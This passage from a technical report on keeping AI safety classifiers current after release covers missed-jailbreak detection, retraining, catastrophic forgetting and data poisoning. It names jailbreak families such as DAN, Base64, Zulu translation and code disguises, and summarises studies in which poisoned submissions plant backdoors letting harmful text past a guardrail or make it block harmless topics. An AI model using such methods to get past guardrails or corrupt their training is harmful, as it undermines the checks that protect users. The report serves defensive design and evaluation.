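*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) describes algorithms with low Stackelberg regret, but they mostly concern linear classifiers, and some require a limit on how far people can alter their data. Chen and colleagues' algorithm also needs one. When the data is a list of numbers, this limit is a distance, but there is no agreed way to measure how far a jailbreak has moved from the plain request.

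### What a delay costs

A simpler calculation is more useful for choosing an update schedule. Suppose attackers try a new jailbreak 50 times a day and it gets past the classifier 40% of the time. If the developer leaves the classifier unchanged for 90 days, the attackers succeed 50 × 0.4 × 90 = 1,800 times. If the developer repairs it after two days and cuts the success rate to 5%, they succeed 40 times before the repair and 50 × 0.05 × 88 = 220 times after it, or 260 in total.

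Attackers may switch to a new method once a repair blocks the old one, though. The last column assumes that they find a replacement ten days after each repair, that it works 40% of the time, and that the developer takes just as long to block it.

| Time to repair | Successes in 90 days, no replacement | Successes in 90 days, with replacements |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 226 | 232 |
| Two days | 260 | 505 |
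| Two weeks | 470 | 1,205 |
| No repair | 1,800 | 1,800 |

Cutting the repair time from two days to one hour prevents 34 successes if the attackers have no replacement attack, but 273 if they keep finding new ones. An hour probably leaves no time for people to test the change, so these figures are roughly what the developer would gain by removing people from the process. The repair time also has to include the time it takes to notice the attack, and a developer who takes a month to notice gains little from a system that retrains overnight.

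A repair can also make the classifier refuse more harmless prompts. Suppose the service receives 20,000 harmless prompts a day and the two-day repair raises the share it flags from 0.5% to 0.6%. That adds 20 needless refusals a day, or 1,760 over the remaining 88 days, while preventing 1,540 successful attacks. Most developers would accept this if the attack extracted instructions for a weapon, but many would hesitate if it extracted rude poems. If the share rises to 1.5% instead, the repair adds 17,600 refusals, more than 11 for each attack it prevents. The developer could send the new flags to reviewers instead of refusing the prompts. Reviewers could easily handle 20 extra texts a day, but 200 would be enough work for a separate job.

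### When releases become frequent

If a developer retrains every day on the previous day's attacks, release updates may seem to differ from deployment-time adaptivity only in schedule. Ming and colleagues' system, which the Chinese company Sangfor has used since April 2026, is a good test of this objection. They call it "self-evolving", and it produces a new version of a safety classifier 16 to 24 hours after work on a new threat begins, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the company's manual process.

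It still differs from AdaptiveGuard on the four questions. The weights change in both, but at Sangfor a security team first confirms each threat, using live traffic, its own test attacks and published research. Language models then write most of the new training texts, and the new classifier trains offline. It replaces the old one only if it reaches an F1 of at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. A user's prompt can't change the classifier by itself, so these are release updates, although people spend only about two hours on each. Ming and colleagues say they deliberately keep the human confirmation because it makes the system hard to poison.

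The paper is inconsistent about where each round of training starts. In its update equation, a round starts from the current version, but in the detailed description, it starts from the base model. The description is probably right. If so, the developer can discard a bad round without affecting later ones, whereas a continuously updated classifier can be restored only if someone saved its earlier states.

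The objection is stronger on evidence. Nobody can run a bounty test like Anthropic's between daily releases. Sangfor's automatic check uses fixed test sets, and adaptive attackers can use attacks the sets don't contain. The check also limits losses only relative to the previous version, so six releases could each lose 5 points on the same earlier threat and all pass. This didn't happen in the six rounds that Ming and colleagues report, but also comparing every candidate with a fixed older version would rule it out.

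A person who has to approve a release every hour will soon do so without reviewing it. The changes are then "release updates" in name only, and the developer should answer the fourth question with "nobody".

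## Running a classifier that learns from live traffic

Keeping a classifier up to date after release takes five steps, whether the developer issues new versions or lets the classifier change by itself:

1. Notice a possible mistake.
2. Find the correct label.
3. Create related examples.
4. Update the classifier.
5. Measure how it handles the new attack and everything it handled before.

Suppose harmful requests written as old-fashioned letters start getting past a classifier. The developer has to find one of the letters, confirm that it is harmful and write more in the same style. Some of the new letters must be harmless, or the classifier may learn to flag anything that begins "Dear Sir". After retraining, the developer tests the classifier on letters it wasn't trained on and on all the old attacks.

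### Noticing a miss

Noticing the mistake is the hardest step, because the system treats a missed attack like a harmless prompt. Reading random samples of traffic rarely turns one up. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful and the classifier misses 5% of those, one prompt in 200,000 is a miss. A person who read 100 prompts a day would find one about every five and a half years.

The developer therefore needs another signal to pick out suspicious prompts. AdaptiveGuard uses unfamiliarity. For each prompt *x*, Yang and colleagues average the numbers that represent its tokens in the classifier's second-to-last layer, which gives a list *f*(*x*). They then compute the Mahalanobis distance from this list to the average safe training prompt and to the average unsafe one:

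$$d_c(x)=\sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)}$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average for class *c*, and Σ describes how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. If the numbers are uncorrelated, the distance measures each number's difference from the average in standard deviations. Suppose a prompt differs from the average by 3 on each of two numbers, whose standard deviations are 1 and 5. The distance is $\sqrt{3^2+0.6^2}$, or about 3.06, and nearly all of it comes from the number that varies less. AdaptiveGuard labels a prompt unfamiliar if its distance to the nearer class exceeds a threshold. Setting the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training prompts' distances worked best.

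Yang and colleagues tested this on 1,050 jailbreaks and 954 ordinary prompts. The classifier flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks with a precision of 96.8%, which implies it also flagged about 33 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. If only one live prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, a classifier with the same rates would flag about 36 ordinary prompts for every jailbreak it caught. Its training had also included 17,176 jailbreaks from another collection, to help it tell jailbreaks from ordinary language.

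AdaptiveGuard's detector looks for unfamiliar text, so it can miss harmful prompts that look ordinary. Ming and colleagues tested it on six threats that had got past Sangfor's classifier. It flagged none of the texts for two of them: false claims about which country a place belongs to, and dangerous safety advice, such as what to do about a gas leak. For the other four, it marked only 20% to 60% of the texts as unfamiliar. Ming and colleagues built a competing system, so they had an interest in this result, but the weakness follows from AdaptiveGuard's design, because bad advice about a gas leak reads much like good advice.

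Sangfor's system looks for unfamiliar meanings instead. It measures the average distance from each conversation to the ten most similar texts in the training data, then groups the conversations that are unusually far away. A group goes to the security team once it reaches 30 conversations. This threshold keeps single odd prompts from wasting the team's time, but it can also filter out attacks that only a few people use. Ming and colleagues consider automatic detection unreliable for new jailbreak techniques, so the team also relies on customers' reports and security forums to find those.

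A second safety check is another possible signal. *Lattice* (Broadhurst, Safi and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail made of written rules that a language model applies to each conversation. A general-purpose guardrail checks the same conversations, and the system records a possible miss whenever the general guardrail flags something that none of the rules caught. This method can't detect harm that both checks miss. In the paper's comparison, Llama Guard 3 8B caught only half of the harmful conversations, so the choice of general guardrail matters a lot.

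The developer can also detect jailbreaks by testing what a prompt does to the language model. The monitor in *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) starts with prompts that drew a harmful answer. It separates the suspected jailbreak from the request it carries, combines the jailbreak with other requests known to be harmful, and checks whether the model answers those too. It missed 4.1% of jailbreaks at a false alarm rate of 1%, which is worse than the paper's best classifier, but it found some new kinds of attack that the classifier had missed. The researchers suggest using it to alert human analysts, since its false alarms may make it unsuitable for retraining a classifier automatically.

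With any of these signals, a developer's records will make the classifier look better than it is. Suppose 100 attacks get through each week and the developer learns of 70 from the signal. If an update stops all 70, every known miss has been fixed, but 30 attacks a week still get through. Attackers who notice which attacks still work will then use them more often.

### Finding the right label

When Sangfor's security team confirms a threat, it also writes a description of where harmful text ends and harmless text begins, with at least 30 examples. For gambling, coaching someone to bet is harmful, while discussing how to regulate casinos is not. The models that write the new training data and the models that check it both use this description.

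Yang and colleagues give no such procedure for AdaptiveGuard. An unfamiliar prompt triggers an update, but in their experiments every prompt used for an update was a known jailbreak, so the correct label was always "unsafe". If only one in 1,000 live prompts were a jailbreak, a version that gave every unfamiliar prompt that label would learn mostly from harmless prompts mislabelled as unsafe.

Piet and colleagues tested retraining a classifier on its own predictions, which is cheaper than collecting human labels. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. A classifier trained on the first month and then frozen missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. They retrained another version every week, using human labels for the first month and the classifier's own labels after that. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, weekly retraining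 reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, about the same reduction as when humans labeled every prompt.

Training a classifier on its own labels can work if attacks change gradually. Suppose this week's version of a jailbreak scores 0.7, so the classifier labels it harmful and trains on it. Next week's version would have scored 0.45, but after the retraining it scores 0.6 and also gets the right label. If the next version is so different that it scores only 0.2, the classifier labels it harmless and the retraining reinforces the mistake. Piet and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails on completely new attacks.

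They also assume that attackers don't know about the classifier or adapt to it. They simulated part of their timeline by drawing each day's jailbreaks from archived copies of a website, in proportion to users' votes. Popular jailbreaks may well change slowly when people copy them from a website, but someone trying to defeat a particular classifier has a strong reason to make a bigger change.

### Turning a few examples into many

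An attack prompt that the classifier misses contains both a method of attack and a particular request, and the classifier needs to learn the method. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) studies how much a guardrail can learn from a few observed attacks. The experiment assumes that the developer can detect harmful answers after sending them to users, so it does not test detection, which is the hardest step.

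The researchers used six attack strategies against three language models, with Llama Guard 2 screening the prompts. For each strategy, another language model received an observed attack, summarised how it worked and wrote similar attacks with different harmful requests. This produced 1,000 new examples per strategy. The researchers compared five ways of using them:

- fine-tuning the classifier
- training a small separate classifier on numerical representations of the prompts
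- generating text patterns to block
- showing the existing classifier the most similar known attacks alongside each new prompt
- adding protective text to the user's prompt

Fine-tuning the classifier worked best. After one observed attack per strategy, it reduced the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on new prompts using the same strategy and 93.6% on altered versions of the strategy. For an attack that had worked half the time, these reductions would leave success rates of about 0.2% and 3.2%. Blocking text patterns also cut the success rate more than fifteenfold on the original strategies, but did considerably worse on altered ones. This suggests that a daily blocklist can help temporarily against copied attacks but is a poor defence against people who can change them.

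Peng and colleagues set the fine-tuned classifier's threshold to match the original system's refusal rate, and refusals on WildChat rose only slightly. They note that the increase may have been small partly because they trained the classifier on WildChat's harmless prompts, which Llama Guard 2 had probably not seen. They also chose the altered attacks in advance instead of designing them against the updated classifier, so the 93.6% probably overstates how well it would defend against an adaptive attacker.

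Sangfor does something similar in production, but about half of the roughly 4,000 texts it produces each round are harmless. For a new jailbreak technique, the system rewrites harmless requests in the style of the attack, much as DARWIN does. For a new category of harm, it writes harmless texts on the same subject.

The current classifier then labels each text eight times. The system keeps every text the classifier gets wrong at least once or labels with an average confidence of 0.8 or less. It also keeps some easy texts, especially from the class the classifier already handles well. Training only on the hard texts lowered F1 by about 9 points on each of the two threats Ming and colleagues tested. The selected mix of 2,200 to 2,800 texts did about as well as the full set of 4,000, or slightly better.

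### Updating without forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities while a neural network learns new ones. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks on computer networks, sorts the remedies into three groups. Developers can penalise changes that would disrupt earlier tasks, mix old examples into the new training data, or add new parameters for each new task. Too much protection against forgetting leaves the classifier unable to learn new attacks.

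AdaptiveGuard uses LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small addition to them. For a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, with the setting that Yang and colleagues use, LoRA learns one grid of 1,000 by 32 and another of 32 by 1,000, then adds their product to the original. It trains 64,000 numbers instead of a million. The whole classifier has only 137 million parameters, and an update on one prompt takes 0.6 seconds.

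Sangfor includes all the texts kept so far in each round's training set, and training takes about six hours. If the new version scores below 90 on the new threat, the system generates new data. If it fails the automatic check for any other reason, it goes through an extra stage of reinforcement learning, which adds about eight hours. After a second failure, people take over.

A system can also store what it learns outside its weights. *EvoDefense* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) combines a classifier with a guard model that has a memory. When the classifier flags a request, the guard model writes a summary of it with instructions for answering safely, and the protected language model receives this text instead of the request. Another model scores the answer from 1 to 10. If the score is too low, the guard model tries again with a record of what failed.

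During training, the system stores these attempts in a library, and the guard model learns from pairs of better and worse ones. The library doesn't help after release in the system that Li and colleagues tested, because they blocked access to it. They also froze the guard model and the classifier. The guard model could use only failed attempts at the current request, so nothing it learned from one request affected the next, and by the four-question test, nothing changes between releases.

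Retrying within a request still helps. On the language model Qwen-7B-chat, one attack's success rate fell from 8.1% with one defence attempt to 2.8% with two, and more attempts made little difference. Li and colleagues also trained the classifier further on one additional attack method. For prompts aimed at Qwen-7B-chat, its miss rate fell from 15.3% to 0.9% on that method and from 14.7% to 1.3% on a similar one. On an older attack, the miss rate rose from zero to 0.6%, or about two prompts in 320, which is at most slight forgetting. This training took place offline, and the researchers don't report how it affected false alarms.

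Lattice's updates only edit its written rules, although Ming and colleagues group it with systems that retrain the classifier. Broadhurst and colleagues built six rules from 100 labelled conversations, then ran the system on 100 conversations about a different subject. It found eight possible misses, used an attacking model to help turn them into 24 test conversations, and made five changes to the rules. F1 rose from 86% to 93%.

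Lattice sensibly restores the old rules if F1 falls, but calculating F1 requires correct labels. The researchers used a dataset that already had them, whereas a live service would need people to supply them. The final score also seems to come from the same 100 conversations that guided the changes, so the 7-point gain may partly reflect rules fitted to those conversations.

### Testing new attacks and old abilities

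Yang and colleagues tested AdaptiveGuard on ten published attacks. AIM and DAN ask the language model to play a character, Deep Inception uses layers of fiction, and another attack combines several instructions. Self Cipher, Caesar Cipher and Base64 involve ciphers or encodings, and another translates the request into Zulu. SmartGPT and Code Chameleon hide the request in program code or code-like text. Llama Guard 8B, a much larger classifier than AdaptiveGuard, blocked 72% of 100 plain harmful prompts but only 12% of the same prompts in Base64.

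AdaptiveGuard started from the same version for each attack and learned from about 50 examples, one at a time. After each example, the researchers tested it on 50 other prompts made with the same attack. AdaptiveGuard reached its best result after a median of two examples, although the slowest attack took 38. Llama Guard, updated in the same way, needed a median of four. The Base64 and Zulu attacks were among the hardest to learn.

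Learning from two examples is very fast, perhaps suspiciously so. All the examples were harmful, so the classifier could have blocked every attack in Zulu by learning to flag anything in Zulu. The tests can't rule this out because they included no harmless questions in Zulu, Base64 or any of the other disguises.

The researchers tested AdaptiveGuard on the 954 ordinary prompts after each update. F1 stayed at about 85% and never changed by more than 0.4 points, which they take as evidence of minimal forgetting. However, 640 of those prompts are harmful, so a classifier that flagged every prompt would have perfect recall, 67% precision and an F1 of 80.3%, less than 6 points below AdaptiveGuard's.

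The results for full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, are more worrying. It blocked 100% of the new attacks, and F1 on the ordinary prompts was 80.0% or 80.1% regardless of the attack, almost exactly what a classifier would score if it flagged everything. The benign pass rate would show whether the classifier was doing that, but Yang and colleagues report only F1.

Yang and colleagues also trained a single classifier on all ten attacks in turn. It blocked 100% of the test prompts for every attack. In a version where training on each attack was meant to stop early, at a 95% success rate, it blocked 98% on average. They conclude that the classifier remembers earlier attacks. But as they describe the test, they measured each attack after the updates for that attack, which shows how well the classifier learned it. To measure forgetting, they would have to retest the first attack after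 training on the tenth. In the early-stopping version, the classifier blocked 86% of Base64 prompts, below the 95% at which training should have stopped. That could be a sign of forgetting, though they attribute it to Base64 needing more training.

Ming and colleagues did return to earlier threats. They measured F1 on each threat for every version of Sangfor's classifier:

| Threat | Original version | After its own round | After all six rounds |
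|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| False territorial claims | 21.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 61.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Requests disguised as mathematics | 58.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

The classifier's score on each threat fell by no more than 0.6 points after that threat's own round. On six public test sets, the final version scored between 0.2 points lower and 3 points higher than the original. This is good evidence that retraining on all the old material prevents forgetting, at least over six rounds.

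The updates also reduced false alarms. The original version caught 97.4% of harmful role-play prompts but flagged 66.9% of the harmless ones. After the role-play round, it caught 97.7% and flagged 1.7%. For gambling, recall rose from 42.6% to 98.9%, and false alarms fell from 17.8% to 1.5%.

The measured gains may be larger than users would notice, because the original version's errors may be more common in the test sets than in ordinary traffic. Ming and colleagues describe the sets as harmful prompts that the live classifier let through and harmless ones that it wrongly flagged. The sets can't consist only of such errors, since the original version caught nearly all the harmful role-play prompts.

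Part of the improvement also comes from a change in what counts as harm. One test prompt assumes that the Chinese city of Chongqing belongs to South Korea. Llama Guard 3 8B scored an F1 of 0.9 out of 100 on such claims, most likely because its developers never meant it to flag them. Sangfor's classifier learned its owner's policy, which is useful but different from resisting an attack.

From April to June 2026, 15 threats required an update, and the system handled 14 of them. The company's security team had previously handled at most three or four a month. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, for which the models could not write good examples. A developer who serves many such languages would probably see more failures of this kind.

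### Live traffic and replayed attacks

The six systems differ most in how they learn of a mistake and who labels it:

| System | Trigger | Source of the label | What changes | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveGuard | An unfamiliar prompt | Known in advance in the experiment | Small additions to the weights | 0.6 seconds per example |
| Sangfor's system | Reports, test attacks or a group of unfamiliar conversations | Security team | All the weights | 16 to 24 hours |
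| Rapid Response | A harmful answer found afterwards | Judging model | The classifier's weights, in the best version | Not measured |
| JailbreaksOverTime | A weekly schedule | The classifier itself | The classifier's weights | Up to a week |
| EvoDefense | A low score for an answer | Scoring model | Nothing lasting in use | Within the same request |
| Lattice | A general guardrail flags what the rules miss | General guardrail, with dataset labels for the score | Written rules | Not reported |

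Sangfor's figure leaves out the time that the attack spent unnoticed, which Ming and colleagues don't estimate.

| System | Measured gain | Effect on harmless prompts | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveGuard | A median of 100% of each new attack blocked | No separate figure | Published attacks in a simulated sequence |
| Sangfor's system | F1 on six threats rose from 22–84 to 96–99 | False alarms fell on both threats with figures | Prompts saved mainly from live traffic |
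| Rapid Response | Attack success fell by 99.6%, or 93.6% for altered attacks | Slightly more refusals | Benchmark attacks |
| JailbreaksOverTime | Misses fell from 4% to 0.3% | False alarms held at 0.1% | Dated prompts replayed in order, partly simulated |
| EvoDefense | Adaptive attacks on four open models fell from 31–45% success to 6–11% | A judge preferred the answers 0.8 to 2.5 points less often | Benchmark attacks |
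| Lattice | F1 rose from 86% to 93% | No separate figure | Labelled conversations from a dataset |

Only Sangfor's results come from a classifier that was protecting real users while it was being updated. AdaptiveGuard grew out of work with Transurban, a toll-road company with a customer service chatbot, but Yang and colleagues tested it by applying known attacks to existing prompts.

Even at Sangfor, the F1 scores come from running saved prompts through each version offline. Ming and colleagues don't report how many attacks succeeded per day before and after an update, so their results can't show whether attackers gave up or switched to something else. Replayed prompts have this limitation in all of these studies.

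Sangfor's changes are release updates, but it isn't clear whether a person approves each one. Ming and colleagues write that people act only to confirm a threat or take over a failed round, but they also mention a "release review" without describing it.

A shadow deployment of the new version would give better evidence. People would label the prompts on which the new and old versions disagree. If they disagree on 200 prompts out of a million, labelling those 200 is enough to count the errors the update fixed and the errors it introduced. Attacks that both versions miss would still go unnoticed.

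## Approving updates and protecting them from manipulation

When a developer retrains a classifier on live traffic, anyone who can send a prompt may be able to add to its training data. Users can also influence the labels by complaining about refusals, reporting jailbreaks, or sending so many similar prompts that a program treats them as a new kind of attack. Freezing the classifier prevents users from changing it between releases, but they can still influence the next version if the developer trains it on what they sent.

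The new data can be bad in four ways, only two of which involve an attacker.

| Problem | Example | Effect | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning that lets harmful text pass | An attacker teaches the classifier to treat some feature as a sign of safety | Harmful texts with that feature get through | Tracing and reading the training texts |
| Poisoning that blocks harmless text | A company gets questions about a rival's product labelled harmful | The service refuses harmless questions about the product | Measuring the benign pass rate topic by topic |
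| Honest labelling errors | A reviewer misunderstands the policy on pesticides | Misses or false alarms, depending on the error | Having a second person label a sample |
| Feedback bias | Reviewers see only texts that the classifier flagged | The classifier keeps missing what it already misses | Reviewing some texts that it passed |

### Poisoning a spam filter

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a filter that learns how strongly each word suggests spam. They assumed that an organisation regularly retrains the filter on its incoming mail. The attacker could write the body of some of these emails, but the filter always learned from them with the correct label, spam.

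The attack emails shared much of their vocabulary with ordinary mail, so the filter came to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. When attack emails made up 1% of a training set of about 10,000 messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. But the emails were so long that, at 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail combined, so a limit on length would have weakened the attack.

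A narrower attack tried to block one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. With 100 attack emails added to 5,000 others, the filter misclassified the target as spam or "unsure" 32% of the time.

As a defence, Nelson and colleagues trained small filters with and without each new message and rejected any message that caused many extra mistakes on a validation set. This caught every email from the broad attack without rejecting any of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the narrow attack, because the validation set didn't contain the future email that the attacker wanted to block. Resetting the thresholds after training kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but the filter then classified almost all the spam as "unsure".

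We can infer little from the 36% about a modern safety classifier, which judges words in context instead of scoring each one separately. But the defences failed for more general reasons. Correct labels didn't prevent the damage, and testing on typical messages didn't reveal an attack on an unusual message.

### Does a large training set dilute the poison?

A small number of bad training examples can change a model's behaviour, even among millions of good ones. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this on language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters by planting a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Here the trigger was a phrase that made the model write gibberish.

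At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor and 100 were not, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents were 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

Another experiment was closer to a classifier update. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

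This is a good reason to limit the number of texts from each source instead of the percentage. A 1% limit allows 10 texts in a batch of 1,000, but 1,000 texts in a pool of 100,000.

The result transfers only partly to a classifier retrained on reviewed traffic. In Souly and colleagues' study, the attacker supplied both the harmful requests and the answers the model learned to give, and nobody reviewed them. A person who sends prompts to a classifier controls the text but usually not the label. The study also covered only simple backdoors, and further training on clean data gradually weakened one of them.

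### Poisoning a guardrail

The closest evidence is *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which describes an attack on the Rapid Response method. In that method, a language model turns a few observed jailbreaks into many training examples. The researchers retrained Llama Guard 4, a Meta classifier with 12 billion parameters, on 3,000 generated jailbreaks and 3,000 harmless conversations from WildChat.

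The attacker could submit jailbreaks but couldn't change the harmless data or any labels. A judging model also had to accept each submission as harmful. Some submissions manipulated the model that wrote the training examples into producing texts that served the attacker. That model wrote about three texts per submission, so 18 tampered submissions were enough to poison about 1% of the training data.

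In one set of attacks, the attacker tried to make the classifier block harmless questions on a chosen subject. The poisoned classifiers flagged 98% of exam questions on professional law, 96% on econometrics, 75% on international law, 73% on machine learning and 47% on high-school biology. The average across these five subjects was 77.8%, compared with 4.7% for subjects the attacker hadn't targeted. Without poisoning, the classifier flagged almost none. In another test, the attacker targeted any question mentioning ChatGPT. The poisoned classifier flagged at least 95% of these, but fewer than 20% of questions about Claude or Gemini.

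A developer who normally sees a false alarm rate of 0.5% would probably notice a rise to 4.7%. But some attacks affected related subjects much more than other attacks did, so a well-aimed attack could be harder to see in the overall rate.

The other set of attacks planted backdoors that let harmful text pass. With one trigger, the classifier missed 96% of plain harmful requests. With another, it missed 87%, compared with 6% for an unpoisoned classifier. The second trigger worked less well on jailbreaks, and in one test the classifier missed 55% of them. Some triggers also worked when the researchers reworded them, so searching the data for a repeated phrase may not find the poisoned examples. The poisoned classifiers had reached at least 90% accuracy on validation texts for each type of attack, so they could easily have passed an ordinary release test.

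Huang and colleagues tested two defences. One was a language model that screened submissions, which missed 10.3% of the tampered ones and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the untampered ones. At that miss rate, an attacker would need about 175 tampered submissions to get 18 through. With the type that was hardest to detect, the attacker would need only 75. The screen therefore works best with a limit on how much each source can submit.

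The other defence was to generate the training examples with a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in its input. This cut false alarms on professional law from 98% to zero. However, the researchers tested it only on that subject, and they didn't adapt their attack to either defence.

These results apply most directly to a developer who automates the whole process. Reviewers who read the generated texts would have a good chance of noticing a question about contract law labelled as a jailbreak. If 2% of the texts labelled harmful are poisoned, a random sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one. Reviewing only the submissions isn't enough, because a tampered submission can still look like a real jailbreak. Removing the generator isn't a complete defence, because the backdoors also worked when the researchers put the poisoned texts directly into the training data.

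### Learning only from what the classifier flags

Suppose a service receives 100 harmful prompts a week, 50 written as role-play and 50 as old-fashioned letters. The classifier flags 45 of the role-play prompts and 5 of the letters, and reviewers label only the flagged prompts. The new training data then contains nine times as many role-play prompts as letters.

After retraining, the classifier might catch 48 role-play prompts and the same 5 letters, for a true recall of 53%. Its recall would look perfect in the developer's records, because the classifier had flagged every prompt that reviewers confirmed as harmful.

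Ming and colleagues found this kind of gap in AdaptiveGuard. After they gave it the chance to adapt, its F1 was 93.6 on harmful requests in classical Chinese but 18.8 on the false territorial claims, none of which its detector had flagged.

Reviewers can partly correct the bias by reading a random sample of prompts that the classifier passed. Suppose 2,000 prompts a week score between 0.3 and 0.5, just below the threshold. Reviewers read 200 of them and find three harmful ones. Since they read one prompt in ten, they estimate 30 misses in that range. With only three cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 88, but even 6 would disprove the perfect recall in the records. The sample doesn't cover prompts scoring below 0.3, so reviewers should read some of those too.

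### Twenty wrong labels

Suppose an update adds 1,000 examples, 25 on each of 40 topics. Half the topics contain only harmful texts, and the other half contain only harmless ones. Reviewers have labelled 20 harmless texts as harmful, so 2% of the labels are wrong.

A simple classifier learns one score per topic, the share of that topic's examples labelled harmful, and flags the topic if the score exceeds 0.5. The errors are either scattered, one in each harmless topic, or concentrated in questions about garden chemicals.

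| | Scattered errors | Concentrated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels in the update | 20 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 |
| Wrong labels on garden chemicals | 1 of 25 | 20 of 25 |
| Learned score for garden chemicals | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Harmless questions about garden chemicals | All pass | All flagged |

Scattered errors do no damage here because correct labels outnumber them in every topic. If the concentrated errors instead marked 20 of 25 attacks written as letters as harmless, the score for letters would be 0.20 and every attack in that form would get through.

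Older data can protect the classifier. If the training pool already held 200 correctly labelled questions about garden chemicals, the score would be 20/225, or 0.09. Concentrated errors are therefore most dangerous for new topics and new attacks, which are the usual reasons for an update. A real classifier is less predictable than this one, because it may spread the mistake to related topics or learn a feature that the mislabelled questions share and the older ones lack.

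The damage is easy to miss in an overall test. If 0.2% of a service's 20,000 daily harmless prompts concern garden chemicals, the update causes 40 needless refusals a day and lowers the benign pass rate from 99.5% to 99.3%. In a test of 1,000 harmless prompts, the updated classifier would flag about seven instead of five, a difference that could easily be chance. In a test of 50 harmless questions about garden chemicals, it would flag all 50.

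If one reviewer labels every question on a topic, a single misunderstanding can have the same effect as an attacker poisoning the data, so it is safer to divide each topic among reviewers.

### From new examples to a new version

The developer in this example could handle the update in eight steps:

1. **Record where the data came from.** Each text needs a record of its source, date and reviewer. If a model generated it, the record should also name the user's text that it was based on.
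2. **Limit each source's influence.** Suppose no source may supply more than five texts. It takes 13 wrong labels to push garden chemicals over the threshold, so an attacker would need at least three sources. Accounts that appear to belong to the same person should count as one.
3. **Review samples from every topic.** Reading three texts per topic means 120 in total.
4. **Train a candidate offline.** The live version stays unchanged.
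5. **Test the candidate.** The tests cover the new attack, older attacks and harmless traffic, with a short period of adaptive attack as in the original release test.
6. **Run it without acting on its outputs.** The old version still makes the decisions during this shadow deployment.
7. **Release it gradually.** It handles a small share of the traffic first.
8. **Keep a way back.** The old weights, threshold, rules and memory should be ready to restore together.

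The limit in step 2 has to count generated texts, or one submission could become hundreds of training examples. But counting them would remove much of what makes Rapid Response fast. As a compromise, a person could read the observed attack and describe it in their own words, so that the generator never receives the user's text. The developer could then exempt examples generated from that description from the limit but still review a sample of them.

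The conditions below are illustrative. They assume a live version that passes 99.5% of harmless prompts.

| Stage | Condition to continue | Condition to stop or roll back |
|---|---|---|
| Label review | At most 5 errors in 120 texts, with no more than one in any topic | Two errors in a topic, which means relabelling the whole topic |
| New attack | At least 90% of 200 unseen examples flagged | Below 90% |
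| Older attacks | Recall for each family within 2 points of the live version and 3 points of a fixed older version | A larger fall in any family |
| Harmless prompts | At least 99.4% of 10,000 pass, and at least 95% in each topic | Either figure lower |
| A week without acting on outputs | At most 0.6% of traffic flagged | A higher rate, or a cluster of new false alarms on one topic |
| 10% of traffic for a day, then 50%, then all | At most 20 flags per 2,000 prompts | More than 20 flags, or a serious miss that the old version would have caught |

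The batch with scattered errors has about a 97% chance of passing the label review. The batch with concentrated errors has about a 9% chance, because at least two of the three texts about garden chemicals are usually mislabeled. If it passes, the topic test will catch it. A purely random sample of 120 texts would contain about as many errors on average, but a reviewer would be less likely to notice that they were concentrated.

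The first stage of the release has to be large enough to reveal a problem. With 20,000 prompts a day, a 10% release covers 2,000 and should produce about 10 flags. The limit of 20 flags gives a false alarm about 0.2% of the time and detects a tripled flag rate about 96% of the time. A 1% release would produce about one flag on a normal day and about three if the rate had tripled, which is too small a difference to act on.

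The garden chemical error would probably go unnoticed even in the 10% release, where it would add only about four flags a day. In the run on all traffic, it would add 40. If the two versions otherwise disagreed on 60 prompts a day, garden chemicals would account for 40% of the disagreements, and reviewers would soon notice.

Attackers could also try to force a rollback by sending many prompts that the new version will flag. The developer should therefore keep the old version running in the background during the release. If the old version's flags rise by the same amount, the increase probably comes from a change in traffic rather than from the new classifier.

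Rolling back an update reopens the vulnerability it closed, so the developer may need to send suspected attacks to reviewers until the next candidate is ready. The developer must also remove the bad examples from the training pool, or that candidate will learn from them again. If records show where each example came from, the developer can remove everything from one source.

This procedure is much better at catching labelling errors than backdoors, because the developer doesn't know which trigger to test. The developer therefore has to rely mostly on records, source limits and review to guard against backdoors. There is evidence for some steps, such as Sangfor's automatic checks before release, but no published experiment appears to have tested the whole procedure against deliberate poisoning.

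### What EU law requires

Under the EU AI Act, a classifier can qualify as an AI system whether it is frozen at release or keeps learning. The Act's definition, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 15 Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity*, covers systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment".

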